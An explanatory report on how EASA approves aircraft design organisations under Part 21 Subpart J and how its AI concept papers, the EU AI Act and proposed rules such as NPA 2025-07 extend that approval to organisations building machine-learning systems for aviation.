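# EASA Design Organisation Approval and its use as a model for AI in aviation and for AI developers

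## How EASA approves aircraft design organisations

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies the designs of civil aircraft, engines and propellers in the European Union and approves the companies that produce those designs. A company normally needs a design organisation approval (DOA) to have an airliner certified or to alter one substantially. *Design Organisations Approvals*, EASA's introduction to the subject, describes a DOA as the recognition that an organisation complies with Part 21 Subpart J. Part 21 is the annex to Regulation (EU) No 748/2012 that governs the certification of aircraft and the approval of the organisations that design and build them, and Subpart J covers design organisations. EASA's guidance on machine learning, published in successive issues since 2021, builds on this approval.

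### The design and its designer

EASA issues a type certificate when it accepts that a design, such as an aircraft model, meets the applicable requirements. These requirements are called the design's certification basis. Under EASA's *21.B.70 Certification specifications*, the agency draws them mainly from the detailed technical specifications in force on the day the company applies. If the specifications do not adequately cover a design's novel or unusual features, EASA adds "special conditions", which must establish an equivalent level of safety. The company must then show through calculations, analyses and tests that the design complies with every requirement.

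For a large aircraft this produces far more material than an agency could recheck in full. Under Part 21, the applicant therefore proves compliance, and EASA examines how the applicant does so. Unlike a type certificate, which concerns one design, a DOA concerns the methods behind the design: whether the company has competent people, has someone other than the author check each compliance document, and notices when its own procedures fail.

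EASA both approves design organisations and certifies their designs, because neither would be enough alone. It does not read most of the documents behind a design, so it has to examine the organisation that produces them. It also has to certify each design, because approving an organisation does not set an agreed standard for any particular aircraft. The DOA remains important long after certification, because aircraft stay in service for decades and somebody has to investigate their failures and design their repairs.

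### Who needs an approval

Applicants for a type certificate, a supplemental type certificate or the approval of a major repair have to demonstrate their design capability. A supplemental type certificate is typically for a major change by a company other than the original designer. A DOA is the standard way to demonstrate capability. EASA's *Design Organisations*, a collection of answers to applicants' questions, lists the exceptions: piston engines, fixed or adjustable pitch propellers, and two categories of light aircraft (for aeroplanes, the limit is a take-off mass of 2,000 kg). Designers who don't need a DOA have been able to use "alternative procedures", a manual of design practices that EASA reviews without approving the organisation itself.

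An even lighter route exists under Part 21 Light, a simplified annex for small aircraft. Its scope includes aeroplanes of up to 2,000 kg with no more than four seats, small rotorcraft, gyroplanes and balloons. Instead of obtaining an approval, the designer can become a declared design organisation, whose head signs a form stating that the company has a suitable management system and will keep to it. EASA's rules for these declarations still require the company to have someone check compliance independently and someone monitor the system.

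### What Subpart J requires

An applicant for a DOA sends EASA a form, an outline of its handbook and the terms of approval it wants. The handbook describes the organisation, its procedures, the design work it does and how it controls partners and subcontractors. EASA's acceptable means of compliance for Subpart J are non-binding and show one accepted way to meet a rule. They include a model statement for the head of the design organisation, who by signing it makes the procedures binding on staff and acknowledges that EASA may limit, suspend or revoke the approval. The company therefore writes many of its own working rules, but once EASA has accepted them, a departure from the handbook is itself a regulatory breach.

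The head of the design organisation is responsible for the whole system and nominates a chief of the airworthiness function, who manages compliance and deals with EASA, and a chief of independent monitoring. Technical departments need enough experienced staff with the authority to do their jobs. EASA mentions estimates of project hours compared with capacity as evidence of sufficient staffing. The company also needs access to suitable test facilities. EASA assesses the nominated managers but does not approve individuals, whereas the American practice is to designate individual engineers.

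The core of Subpart J is point 21.A.239, which requires a design management system with two elements. The design assurance element controls the design work and the process of showing that the resulting design meets the certification basis. The safety management element covers hazards from the organisation's activities, including some that technical requirements don't address, such as a complicated division of work between partners or a badly handled reorganisation. It consists of a safety policy, a process for identifying and reducing risks, measurement of safety performance, training and a reporting system.

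Safety management is a more recent requirement than design assurance. Older texts refer only to a "design assurance system". Amendments published in 2022 as Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/201 added safety management and aligned design organisations with the framework of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for aviation. EASA advises companies to build safety management into their existing work and accepts simple methods where the risks are low. Since 16 October 2025 design organisations have also had to run an information security management system for risks that could affect aviation safety.

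The system depends on two internal checks. The first covers the product. A compliance verification engineer signs each compliance document, including test programmes and data, and must not have created the data in it. This engineer may work alongside the authors and usually has the same employer. "Independent" here means only that the engineer is not the author, so the check is better at catching mistakes than at resisting commercial pressure on the whole company.

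The other check, independent system monitoring, examines the organisation itself. Auditors who take no part in the work they examine check whether staff follow the procedures and whether the procedures are adequate. They need access to every part of the design organisation and, where necessary, to its subcontractors. When they find a breach, the company has to identify and correct the causes, and the results go to the head of the design organisation. The chief of monitoring should not also run the design or airworthiness functions, but may serve as safety manager if both jobs have sufficient resources. A company may subcontract the monitoring.

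The DOA holder remains responsible for its suppliers. It may take a partner's own DOA into account, but if the partner has none, the holder must satisfy itself and EASA that the partner's design assurance is adequate. A looser arrangement can be used when a vendor designs and builds an item whose inner details the holder may not know. The holder can work from a technical specification, verify that the item meets it, and require the vendor by contract to communicate changes. EASA considers this feasible only for low-risk items.

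The organisation must also learn from reports of problems. EASA's *AMC and GM to Part 21* (2022), the guidance that accompanied the safety management amendments, describes a system that collects reports from operators, maintenance companies and suppliers, along with reports of errors and near misses inside the company. Staff analyse the reports for causes and trends, and determine which ones the company must pass on to the authorities. Under a "just culture" policy, the company commits not to use the reports to blame people for actions consistent with their training and experience. Holders of approvals for minor changes and repairs are exempt from the main collection requirement in Part 21 because such work has no appreciable effect on airworthiness, but the EU's general regulation on occurrence reporting still applies to them.

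If EASA is satisfied, it issues the DOA with terms of approval, which state the products and kinds of design work it covers. Within those terms, the holder may have privileges, which let it perform certain acts without EASA's case-by-case approval. These can include classifying changes as major or minor, approving minor changes, and approving certain major repairs. To obtain each privilege, the holder must demonstrate that it has the organisation, competence and procedures to exercise it, according to EASA's *Evolution of European Technical Standard Order Authorisation process* (2025).

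### Investigation, oversight and findings

An EASA team leader opens the initial investigation with a meeting at which the company presents itself. The team reviews the main processes in outline and then in detail. Once the written procedures are satisfactory, the team audits the company's premises, and sometimes those of suppliers, to check whether practice matches the handbook. It also interviews managers and compliance verification engineers. Meanwhile, the company trains its staff, prepares sample certification projects and carries out internal audits, so that EASA has a working system to examine. In 2015, EASA put the average length of the investigation at about a year and a half, but that estimate predates the safety management element and is now only a rough guide.

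The organisation must correct every finding of non-compliance before it receives the approval. The DOA has no expiry date, but it remains valid only while the organisation complies with the rules, accepts investigations and can show that it controls its design work. EASA must approve significant changes before they take effect, such as a move to new premises, a new head of the design organisation, different principles for internal monitoring, or a substantial loss of staff or experience.

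Oversight normally runs in cycles of up to 24 months, with at least one on-site audit in each. Inspectors assess the management system, examine samples of design work and may arrive unannounced. EASA's published rules for its own conduct allow it to extend the cycle to 36 months for an organisation that manages its risks well, keeps control of changes, has had no serious findings and has corrected lesser ones on time. EASA can extend the cycle to a maximum of 48 months if the organisation also has an approved system for continuously reporting on its safety performance and compliance. It can shorten the cycle again if performance declines.

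EASA classifies findings into two levels. A level 1 finding concerns a breach that may lead to uncontrolled non-compliance and a potentially unsafe condition. Falsified evidence, fraudulent use of the approval, failure to appoint a head of the design organisation, and refusal of access after two written requests also count as level 1. The company has at most 21 working days to correct a level 1 finding. All other breaches are level 2. For both levels, the company must identify the root cause, agree a plan with EASA and show that it has carried out the plan. EASA can enforce these requirements by limiting, suspending or revoking the approval, which can take away an aircraft design company's right to do much of its work.

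### How closely EASA examines a project

Even when a company holds a DOA, EASA decides separately how much of each project to check. This is called its "level of involvement". The applicant divides its certification programme into groups of related tests, analyses and documents, and proposes a level for each group. EASA makes the decision in three steps.

First it estimates the likelihood that the group contains a non-compliance nobody has noticed. This depends on the novelty of the design or of the methods used to show compliance, on their complexity, and on the organisation's performance. EASA then combines the likelihood with criticality, the potential effect of such a non-compliance on safety or the environment, to obtain a risk class from 1 to 4. The class determines the typical involvement, as EASA summarises it:

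| Risk class | Compliance data that EASA reviews | Tests, audits and similar activities that EASA attends |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None |
| 2 | A small portion | None or a small number |
| 3 | A large amount | Some |
| 4 | A large amount, with detailed interpretation of test results | A large number |

The classes differ, for example, in how much EASA takes part in flight testing. In a memorandum on applying the method, EASA (2024) expects to take no part in class 1. In class 2, an EASA crew flies a small, agreed number of the planned test points, and in class 4 it flies a large number.

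A good record lowers the estimated likelihood of a mistake, but it does not change the criticality or novelty of a design. Even in class 1, EASA keeps the right to review any compliance data, and it must revise its involvement if new information appreciably changes the risk. Much of that information comes from the applicant, which proposes the initial level of involvement and must report difficulties as they arise. The method works only if applicants are candid, which is one reason the audits examine a company's behaviour as well as its paperwork.

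### A small cabin change and a large one

Suppose a company has a DOA that covers cabin interiors on large aeroplanes, with the privilege of approving minor changes. An airline asks it to fit a new magazine rack to a cabin partition. The company identifies the parts affected, any mandatory safety instructions for them, and the relevant items in the certification basis, which for a rack mainly concern fire resistance and staying attached in an emergency landing. If its analysis shows no appreciable effect on airworthiness, the change is minor. An authorised signatory in the airworthiness function accepts that classification, and the company records it.

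An engineer then produces the compliance documents the rack needs, and a verification engineer who did not write them checks and signs them. A signatory approves the change in a document that sets out the configuration before and after, the requirements and how the rack meets them, any effect on manuals or limitations, and the evidence of the independent check. EASA takes no part in this, though it can sample the records afterwards. A company without a DOA that covers cabins would have to apply to EASA even for the rack.

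Now suppose the airline wants an enclosed compartment where passengers can rest. In December 2025 EASA invited comments on a special condition for installing an "unoccupied Passenger Rest Compartment", which suggests it considered the existing specifications insufficient. EASA itself must approve any change that adds a special condition to the certification basis. The company would apply with a certification programme, which might treat the structure, fire protection, electrical supply and evacuation separately. EASA could leave routine wiring to an experienced company and still examine the fire protection closely. At the end, the head of the design organisation would sign a declaration of compliance, and EASA would decide whether to approve the change.

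Since 2019, a DOA holder has been able to obtain the privilege of approving "certain major changes" itself. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/897* (2019) restricts this privilege to changes of limited novelty and to holders that have performed satisfactorily on similar changes with EASA involved. In practice, the new change must closely resemble an earlier project, and the whole certification process must repeat one that EASA has already accepted, so a strong reputation in other work does not extend the privilege. EASA also excludes eleven types of change, including those that need a special condition and those that affect a part whose single failure could be catastrophic and whose critical characteristics need special control. The holder regularly sends EASA a list of the changes it has approved.

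### Equipment designers and NPA 2025-11

EASA is revising how designers of individual equipment items, such as seats and cockpit displays, prove their capability. Many of these items receive a European Technical Standard Order (ETSO) authorisation, which shows that they meet a common standard before anyone installs them in an aircraft. At present, only designers of auxiliary power units, the small engines that supply an aircraft with power on the ground, need a DOA to obtain this authorisation. Other designers use alternative procedures. Because EASA does not treat them as approved organisations, they submit all their compliance documents, and EASA's involvement starts at a high level by default.

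EASA's *NPA 2025-11* (2025), a Notice of Proposed Amendment, is a draft rule published for comment in December. It would let equipment designers either declare their design capability under a new Subpart N, or hold a DOA under Subpart J and ask for privileges over minor changes and certain major ones. An earlier concept would have made a DOA compulsory for complex equipment whose failure could have serious effects. EASA chose incentives instead because it judged that a voluntary DOA would be simpler, less prescriptive and close to the American approach.

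A company that took the declared route would face no review before registration and no regular oversight afterwards. EASA planned in June 2025 to keep receiving the full data package from such companies and to judge their performance project by project. A company that chose a DOA would undergo an investigation and recurring audits, and in return could expect less scrutiny of its individual products.

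The comment period ran from 18 December 2025 to 30 April 2026. EASA planned to issue an opinion to the European Commission in the last quarter of 2026 and expected an amending regulation in the first quarter of 2027. Equipment designers remain under the alternative procedures until such a regulation applies.

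## What EASA's concept papers ask of organisations that build or use AI

A machine-learning component learns its behaviour from examples, so engineers often cannot trace what it does back to written requirements as they would with conventional software. The evidence that it is safe depends heavily on how its developer chose the data, trained the model and tested the result. An approved design organisation may have no procedures for that work. In a series of concept papers, EASA has set out what it expects such organisations to change.

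### The roadmap and the concept papers

EASA published its first AI roadmap in February 2020 and replaced it in May 2023. *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* lists organisation approvals among the core activities that AI affects, along with certification, rulemaking and standardisation. The roadmap is a plan of work, and the guidance is in the concept papers.

EASA published Issue 1 in December 2021. It covers Level 1 systems, which assist a human. Issue 2, published in March 2024, adds Level 2 systems, which take decisions automatically under human oversight. Both issues deal only with machine learning. In June 2026 EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 3 and invited comments until 12 August. The proposal extends the guidance to Level 3, where the human may be remote or absent, and to further techniques such as reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and symbolic AI (reasoning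 from explicit knowledge). EASA describes it as the last concept paper planned under the roadmap.

Before formal rules exist, the concept papers show applicants what EASA may expect of them. EASA proposed the first such rules in November 2025 and had yet to respond to comments on them in September 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*).

EASA divides its framework for trustworthy AI into four "building blocks". Trustworthiness analysis establishes what the system is for and assesses its safety, information security and ethical effects. AI assurance covers evidence about the data, training and resulting model (which EASA calls learning assurance) and the explanations that engineers and investigators need. Human factors covers how people work with the system. Safety risk mitigation deals with the uncertainty that remains when nobody can see far enough into the "AI black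 box". For example, a monitor might check the system's outputs and hand over to a conventional backup.

These blocks contain objectives for a particular system. EASA adds organisational provisions because a company must be able to meet those objectives, and because some of the work continues for as long as the system is in service. EASA therefore expects organisations that already need an aviation approval to adapt their processes before they obtain approval for an AI application.

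### From four provisions to eight

Issue 1 has four organisational provisions and Issue 2 has eight:

| Subject | Issue 1 (2021) | Issue 2 (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Review of processes | ORG-01 | ORG-01 |
| Information security | None | ORG-02 |
| Continuous safety assessment | ORG-02 | ORG-03 |
| Continuing ethics assessment | Part of ORG-04 | ORG-04, with a review board |
| Risk management and reports from third parties | ORG-04 | ORG-05 |
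| Auditability | ORG-03 | ORG-06 |
| Training | None | ORG-07 |
| Licensing of end users | None | ORG-08 |

Most of the additions in Issue 2 concern people and security. Issue 1 already had technical objectives on AI-specific security risks. However, its section on organisations mentioned information security only as one of the design organisation processes that AI might affect, and noted that EU regulations did not yet cover it. The EU had adopted such regulations by 2024. The section on competence, which includes the provisions on training and licensing, is also new.

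### The eight provisions

Under ORG-01, the organisation should review its processes and adapt them to AI. EASA suggests no means of compliance for this provision, so its details come from the other seven provisions and from the example of a design organisation that follows them.

ORG-02 calls for continuous assessment of information security risks in the design, production and operation of the AI application. EASA names two kinds of attack a company could consider. In data poisoning, someone alters the training, validation or test data without authorisation. A "sponge example" is an input built to consume so much computing time that the system may stop responding. Poisoning can happen long before anyone installs the system in an aircraft, so the company has to protect its development data as well as the finished product.

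Under ORG-03, the organisation should run a continuous safety assessment based on operational data. It should monitor events in service, look for trends that might erode safety margins, and resolve the problems it finds. Waiting for reports could miss a vision system that slowly becomes less accurate, because the decline may not cause an event that a pilot would notice. In Issue 1, the organisation set target values and thresholds as part of this monitoring. Issue 2 moves this step to the system's safety assessment, where the applicant defines the values in preparation for the monitoring.

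ORG-04 is probably the provision furthest from existing design practice. The organisation should set up an AI ethics review board and a process for continuously checking the system against EASA's ethics guidance. The subjects include over-reliance, manipulation of users, data protection, unfair bias, environmental effects and the loss of human skills. Some of these are obviously linked to flight safety. For example, a pilot who relies too much on a landing aid may fly worse without it. EASA does not specify who should sit on the board, how independent it should be, or whether it can stop a project.

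Under ORG-05, an organisation's risk management has to take account of the particular features of AI. The organisation should give third parties a way to report vulnerabilities, risks or bias. EASA's examples of third parties are suppliers, end users, distributors, workers and the "subjects" of a system. Design organisations already collect reports from operators, maintenance companies and suppliers. The new element is a channel for people who are affected by the system but have no part in operating or maintaining the aircraft.

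ORG-06 requires safety-related AI systems to be auditable by internal and external parties, especially the approving authorities. EASA does not define what an auditor must be able to see. It could be the test results, the training data, the model itself or the whole training environment. The question was still open in September 2026. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities that month, EASA (2026) suggested that authorities ask themselves what expertise, documents and audit access they need, and what they can review directly.

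The last two provisions concern competence. Under ORG-07, the organisation identifies the skills that users of the system need and adapts its training. EASA wants awareness training to reach all levels of personnel, including top management, and considers it equally important for instructors, examiners, regulators and inspectors. Under ORG-08, organisations that operate AI systems, such as airlines, should ensure that their end users' licences and certificates take account of AI. An airline does not write the licensing rules, so it could not satisfy this provision alone.

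### What changes inside a design organisation

EASA's detailed example is a company that holds a design organisation approval. The company would apply for a significant change to its design assurance system before applying to certify the product that contains AI. This lets EASA examine the procedures before it receives evidence produced under them. EASA asks only that the applications come in this order, and does not say that it must have approved the change before the certification project can start.

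AI affects almost every process of the organisation. EASA expects the deepest change in certification, where the organisation needs new methods to show that it meets the objectives for trustworthy AI. It may also need new methods for keeping records of AI-related data, investigating events in which the AI may be the root cause, and monitoring its own system. Internal auditors, for example, need some understanding of machine learning to judge whether a data-labelling procedure is adequate.

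Staff competence has to match the new technology and the new certification process. Classifying changes to an approved AI design as major or minor may require new criteria. The scope of the approval has to reflect the organisation's ability to certify AI products and to use its privileges to approve later changes to them.

EASA's diagram of the affected processes includes several that the text does not explain. Safety management has the note "safety risk assessment", and design suppliers have the notes "methods", "integration" and "supervision". Instructions for continued airworthiness, which tell owners and maintenance companies how to keep an aircraft safe, have no note. The text of this example is almost the same in both issues, although the concept paper grew from 174 pages to 283.

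Approved organisations can also use AI as a tool in their own work, for example to search compliance data. Under the approach in EASA's conference paper, an organisation may not have to qualify such a tool if staff fully and independently verify its output. Qualifying a tool means formally showing that it is dependable enough for its purpose. If a safety-related activity relies on the output without such verification, the organisation should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

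### The limit on critical uses

EASA does not yet accept machine learning for the most critical functions. Aviation engineers give each item of software or hardware in an aircraft system a development assurance level, from A to E, according to how severe the effects of its failure could be. Level A requires the most evidence. EASA states in Issue 2 that it will initially accept only applications whose AI components contain no level A or B items. Comparable limits apply to software for air traffic management.

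EASA's reasons are that it has little experience of how its guidance works in operation, and that no means of compliance is available for some of the harder objectives at the highest levels. Designers of conventional systems can sometimes assign a lower level to an item if an independent one backs it up, but EASA does not want any such reduction for items inside an AI component. It intends to revisit the limit as it gains experience.

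The limit depends on criticality, which is largely separate from the AI level. A Level 1 system only assists a human, but its failure could be dangerous if the human has little time to notice a mistake. A company therefore cannot avoid the limit just by leaving the final decision to the pilot.

The proposed Issue 3 may relax the rule on reducing assurance levels. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned essay on the draft's opening chapters, an AI system that demonstrably makes operations safer overall could qualify for a level one step lower. An EASA board would decide each case, and the reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions.

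### An illustration: a runway-detection aid

The following case is invented but resembles real projects. EASA's use cases include a visual landing guidance system it studied with the company Daedalean. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois named runway overrun alerting as a possible first application.

Suppose a company's approval covers changes to cockpit electronics on large aeroplanes. It wants to install a camera and a neural network that finds the runway during an approach and outlines it on a display. A supplier without a design approval has trained the network. The pilot decides what to do with the information, so this is a Level 1 system.

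The company begins with the safety assessment. If a wrong outline could mislead the crew close to the ground, the network might need level B, and EASA would not accept it. The company therefore restricts the aid to approaches in good visibility and keeps the normal instruments as the pilot's main reference. In this example, its analysis then supports level C, which is within EASA's limit.

**Scope.** The company's terms of approval cover electronic installations but not machine learning. The company applies to EASA for a significant change, with new procedures for data, training and testing, then applies to certify the aid. EASA could accept that the company can certify the aid with EASA's involvement but still withhold the privilege of approving later changes to the network.

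**Competence.** The company needs engineers who can specify suitable data and interpret the test results. The verification engineer who signs the compliance documents needs similar knowledge for the check to be useful, because a network can score well on images that resemble its training data and fail on others.

**Supplier control.** EASA's objectives apply to the applicant, even if another company trained the model. The applicant must be able to show where the images came from, that the training, validation and test sets are separate, that the training process is reproducible, and how the network performs in adverse conditions. Issue 2 has separate objectives for reused models, numbered with the prefix RU, but its section on organisations does not explain how to supervise their suppliers. In practice the applicant would need to audit the supplier's work and have a contract that gives both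 it and EASA access to the supplier's data and training records. It could hardly buy the network as a closed item against a specification, because EASA considers that arrangement feasible only for low-risk items.

This is harder with an off-the-shelf model, because its developer may have trained it for many customers and may refuse to disclose the training data. The company could try to compensate with safety risk mitigation, for example a monitor that compares the outline with the aircraft's navigation data and removes the outline when the two disagree. EASA allows such measures to cover gaps in learning assurance and explainability, but not in the assessments of safety, information security or ethics. The company would still need to know enough about the model to carry out those assessments.

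**Records.** EASA's diagram lists data, hardware, and systems and tools under record keeping. For this aid, the company would keep the exact data sets and labels, the training settings, the network version, and details of the computers used for training and for flight. If the network later misses a runway, investigators can find out which version was flying and what data it was trained on. The company needs its own copies in case the supplier closes.

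**Event monitoring.** Before the aid enters service, the company sets a threshold, such as the maximum share of approaches on which the network may fail to find the runway. A year later the overall figures are still acceptable, but pilots report that the outline disappears when snow covers the runway edges. The company checks the recorded images and finds that the training data contained few snow-covered runways. It limits the aid's use in snow and asks the supplier for a correction.

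**Change classification.** The supplier adds images of snow and retrains the network. The display, the surrounding software and the purpose of the aid stay the same, but retraining can alter the network's behaviour on every approach, including those it previously handled well. Under the existing test, the change is minor only if it has no appreciable effect on airworthiness, and the company cannot know whether it has one until it has tested the new version. The company should repeat the tests of performance, stability and robustness under all the conditions for which the aid is intended, and the test set needs images of snow that the supplier did not use in training.

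EASA acknowledges that AI may require new classification criteria, but does not propose any in this part of the concept paper. The company could write its own, for instance by treating retraining as major whenever it extends the conditions in which the aid may operate or reduces performance in any of them. EASA would then have to judge these criteria without a published standard. The classification determines whether the company can use its privilege or has to apply to EASA, so it matters commercially as well as for safety.

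### How much the provisions settle

The organisational section takes up about five of Issue 2's 283 pages. In it, EASA identifies the right processes but seldom specifies what would be sufficient. Three of the eight provisions (ORG-01, ORG-06 and ORG-08) have no suggested means of compliance, and for the others EASA often only names a body or process that the company should have. The competence section also wrongly cites ORG-06, which is about audits, for awareness programmes.

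This brevity is defensible. Under Part 21, too, the company writes its own procedures and EASA examines whether they work. The guidance covers applications as different as landing aids and corrosion inspection, and detailed requirements for all of them could soon become outdated. EASA says it will complete the suggested means of compliance as it learns from research, certification projects and new industry standards.

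But the general wording of Part 21 works partly because companies and inspectors have detailed guidance and long experience with conventional designs. They have much less of both for machine learning, so two inspectors could reasonably reach different conclusions about the same retraining procedure. The technical guidance has gaps too. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025), a preprint, proposes a method for defining the conditions in which an AI system may operate, on the grounds that EASA makes this definition central to learning assurance but gives developers no further guidance on it.

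The provisions are also not binding. EASA can give the technical objectives legal force in a particular project through special conditions, and according to the roadmap it was already applying the first two concept papers this way in 2023. However, a special condition belongs to the certification basis of one design, so it is poorly suited to requiring an ethics board or a training programme. The organisational provisions are more likely to take effect through the company's handbook. When EASA reviews the significant change to the design assurance system, it can ask for suitable procedures, which then bind the company.

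The limit on critical uses is much more definite than any of this, and it applies however capable the organisation is. EASA would not accept a neural network at level A even from a company with excellent data procedures, a respected ethics board and a long record of good projects.

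## How the guidance is becoming aviation law

EASA's concept papers are guidance, and EASA cannot make them binding on its own. It drafts amendments to aviation regulations, and the European Commission adopts them. EASA published the first of two planned proposals in November 2025. Since July 2026, the Commission has had to take part of the EU's AI Act into account when it adopts aviation rules on certain AI systems.

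### How the AI Act reaches aviation

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Its most detailed requirements concern "high-risk" systems, which include AI safety components in many regulated products. A company that supplies such a component for a lift will have to meet those requirements directly. In aviation and some other sectors, only a few of the Act's provisions on high-risk systems apply directly, and the Act works mainly by amending the sectors' own legislation.

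For aviation, Article 108 of the AI Act amends the Basic Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2018/1139, which gives the Commission its powers to make aviation rules. According to the text on ai-act-law.eu, it adds the same paragraph to several of the articles that grant those powers, starting with Articles 17 and 19 on airworthiness. Under that paragraph, the Commission must take into account the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act when it adopts rules on AI systems that are safety components. Those requirements cover risk management, data, technical documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

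The duty falls on the Commission, not on design organisations or airlines. The Commission can adapt the requirements to aviation rather than copy them, and it is not supposed to interfere with the sector's existing authorities and approval procedures. EASA therefore remains the body that certifies aircraft with AI components.

The AI Act also places duties on the companies behind high-risk systems. One requires providers, roughly the companies that develop a system and supply it under their own name, to run a quality management system. This duty is in Section 3 of Chapter III, as shown in the consolidated text of *Article 17* on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk website. Article 108 refers only to Section 2, so it does not carry the duty over to aviation.

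Other parts of Section 3 do not carry over to aviation law either. Under Article 25, the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of an AI model used in it must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. The company with the runway-detection aid could have used such a rule against a reluctant supplier. Instead, it has to rely on its own contract and on Part 21's requirements for controlling suppliers.

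Organisational duties for aviation AI must therefore come from aviation's own rules. Article 108 requires the Commission to consider Section 2 but does not stop it from adding these duties. Subpart J already requires a design management system, so a second one under the AI Act could have duplicated much of it. But Subpart J was written for conventional designs, and companies still depend on guidance for the AI-specific parts, such as control of training data.

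### What the Digital Omnibus changed

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has been in force since 27 July 2026. It adds the paragraph from Article 108 to seven more articles of the Basic Regulation (27, 31, 32, 36, 39, 50 and 53), which concern aircrew, air operations, aerodromes and air traffic controllers. The recitals describe the change as a technical correction. That is true for aircraft designers, because Article 108 already covered airworthiness, but the change matters more to airports and training organisations, whose rules had been outside the duty.

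Article 108 itself has applied since the same day. The Commission therefore already has to consider the high-risk requirements, although they do not apply to AI in other regulated products until 2 August 2028. The Omnibus sets no date by which aviation rules must reflect them.

The Omnibus also redefines "safety component", which determines which systems the duty covers. A component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. Systems used solely for convenience or efficiency, such as a program that predicts how many meals to load, do not qualify unless their failure would be dangerous. The runway-detection aid would probably qualify even though it only assists the pilot, because a wrong outline could mislead the crew close to the ground.

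The EU could have carried over the organisational duties as well, as it is doing for machinery. The Omnibus moved machinery into the same group of sectors as aviation, but required the Commission to write more of the AI Act into machinery law. According to the legal commentary *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, the new machinery requirements must reflect Articles 17, 19, 72 and 73 as well as Section 2 by 2 August 2028. Those four articles cover quality management, system logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents.

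The European Commission's original proposal, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), amended only the AI Act and the Basic Regulation. Parliament and the Council added the machinery provisions during the negotiations and left the aviation duty limited to Section 2. The recitals contain no explanation for the difference. A likely reason is that aviation authorities already approve and audit organisations and receive reports of incidents, whereas many machine manufacturers need no comparable approval.

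### Rulemaking task RMT.0742

EASA is preparing the aviation rules under a rulemaking task numbered RMT.0742. Its terms of reference, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, divide the work into four subtasks:

1. a regulatory framework for trustworthy AI in aviation that responds to Section 2 of the AI Act
2. generic acceptable means of compliance and guidance to go with it
3. changes to the rules of the aviation domains that Article 108 identifies
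4. changes to the rules of other affected domains, such as aerodromes

EASA wrote this list before the Omnibus. Aerodromes now come under the same legal duty as the domains in the third subtask, so there is less reason for the division.

The terms of reference base the task on Issue 2 of the concept paper. EASA is therefore drafting from material that includes the eight organisational provisions, but it has not committed to making each one a rule. It intends to amend 17 regulations or sets of rules, including the EU's rules on information security in aviation and the regulation that contains Part 21. The affected parties include DOA holders, production organisations, holders of ETSO authorisations, airlines and national authorities.

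This means the task could change Subpart J, but the terms of reference do not specify which points. EASA could add requirements on AI to point 21.A.239, the core of the design management system. It could instead leave the regulation as it is and add means of compliance for organisations that work with AI. These would be quicker to update, but a company could propose another way to meet the rule.

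### What NPA 2025-07 proposes

EASA published NPA 2025-07 on 10 November 2025. Its full title, given in the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025), shows that it contains detailed specifications with associated means of compliance and guidance material, so it covers the first two subtasks. EASA presents it as a response to Section 2 of the AI Act and as a framework that other aviation domains could adopt later.

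The draft specifications, labelled DS.AI, cover the AI techniques in scope, system classification, the domain in which a system may operate, risk assessment and human-centred design. According to Bailey's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, the proposal prepares for AI-based assistance (Level 1) and human-AI teaming (Level 2). It does not cover Level 3.

Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a training magazine article, reports two limits that EASA described. The first is the initial cap on criticality, which also appears in Issue 2. The second is that a safety-related system may not keep learning in operation. Developers have to retrain it offline and introduce each new version through a controlled, documented change process. For a design organisation, every retrained version would then be a design change that someone must classify as minor or major, which makes the lack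 of published classification criteria more pressing.

The proposal affects organisations but is not yet a set of organisation rules. EASA told Halldale that organisations will have to define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations and keep traceable records. It also mentioned the expertise that industry and authorities need. These points resemble the concept paper's provisions on continuous safety assessment and training. EASA plans to link the generic framework to existing aviation regulations in a second NPA, where any amendment of Subpart J would belong.

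The form of the proposal supports the same conclusion. EASA adopts detailed specifications by its own decision. They can become mandatory for a particular design when they enter its certification basis, as airworthiness specifications do, but they bind organisations in general only if a regulation refers to them. The duty in the Basic Regulation also concerns rules that the Commission adopts, so it will matter most at the second stage.

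Some organisational provisions may still find a basis in the AI Act. A diagram in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of slides by Waller, EASA's representative in Southeast Asia, relates the concept paper's ethics guidance to the Act. It places ORG-04, on continuing ethics assessment, and ORG-07, on training, alongside the articles on risk management, data, transparency and human oversight, all of which are in Section 2. Risk management under the Act includes looking for foreseeable harm and, in some cases, training users, so EASA could derive part of both provisions from it. EASA would find it harder to derive a permanent review board.

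### Pilots, a simulator maker and a flight school

Halldale also collected views on the proposal from outside EASA. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, made the most far-reaching objections. It wants humans to remain the sole decision-makers and warns against rules that could give AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical settings. The proposal conflicts with this position because it includes Level 2, where a system makes some decisions automatically.

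The extent of the conflict depends on what counts as a decision. Conventional automation already moves an aircraft's controls without asking the pilot each time, and the pilots' association does not object to that. It considers "black box" systems unsuitable if people cannot understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. Applied strictly, that test would exclude many neural networks. EASA instead asks for as much explanation as users and investigators need, and for safeguards such as independent monitors where uncertainty remains. The pilots' position gives more protection against unforeseen behaviour, but it would rule out systems that perform well in tests and have a reliable backup.

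The association also raised concerns about training data, which may come from recordings of pilots at work. It wants manufacturers to use such data only with pilots' collective consent, never for punishment, and with compensation if the data has commercial value. Pilots who fear how a company will use recordings may report less openly, which would weaken the "just culture" on which safety management depends.

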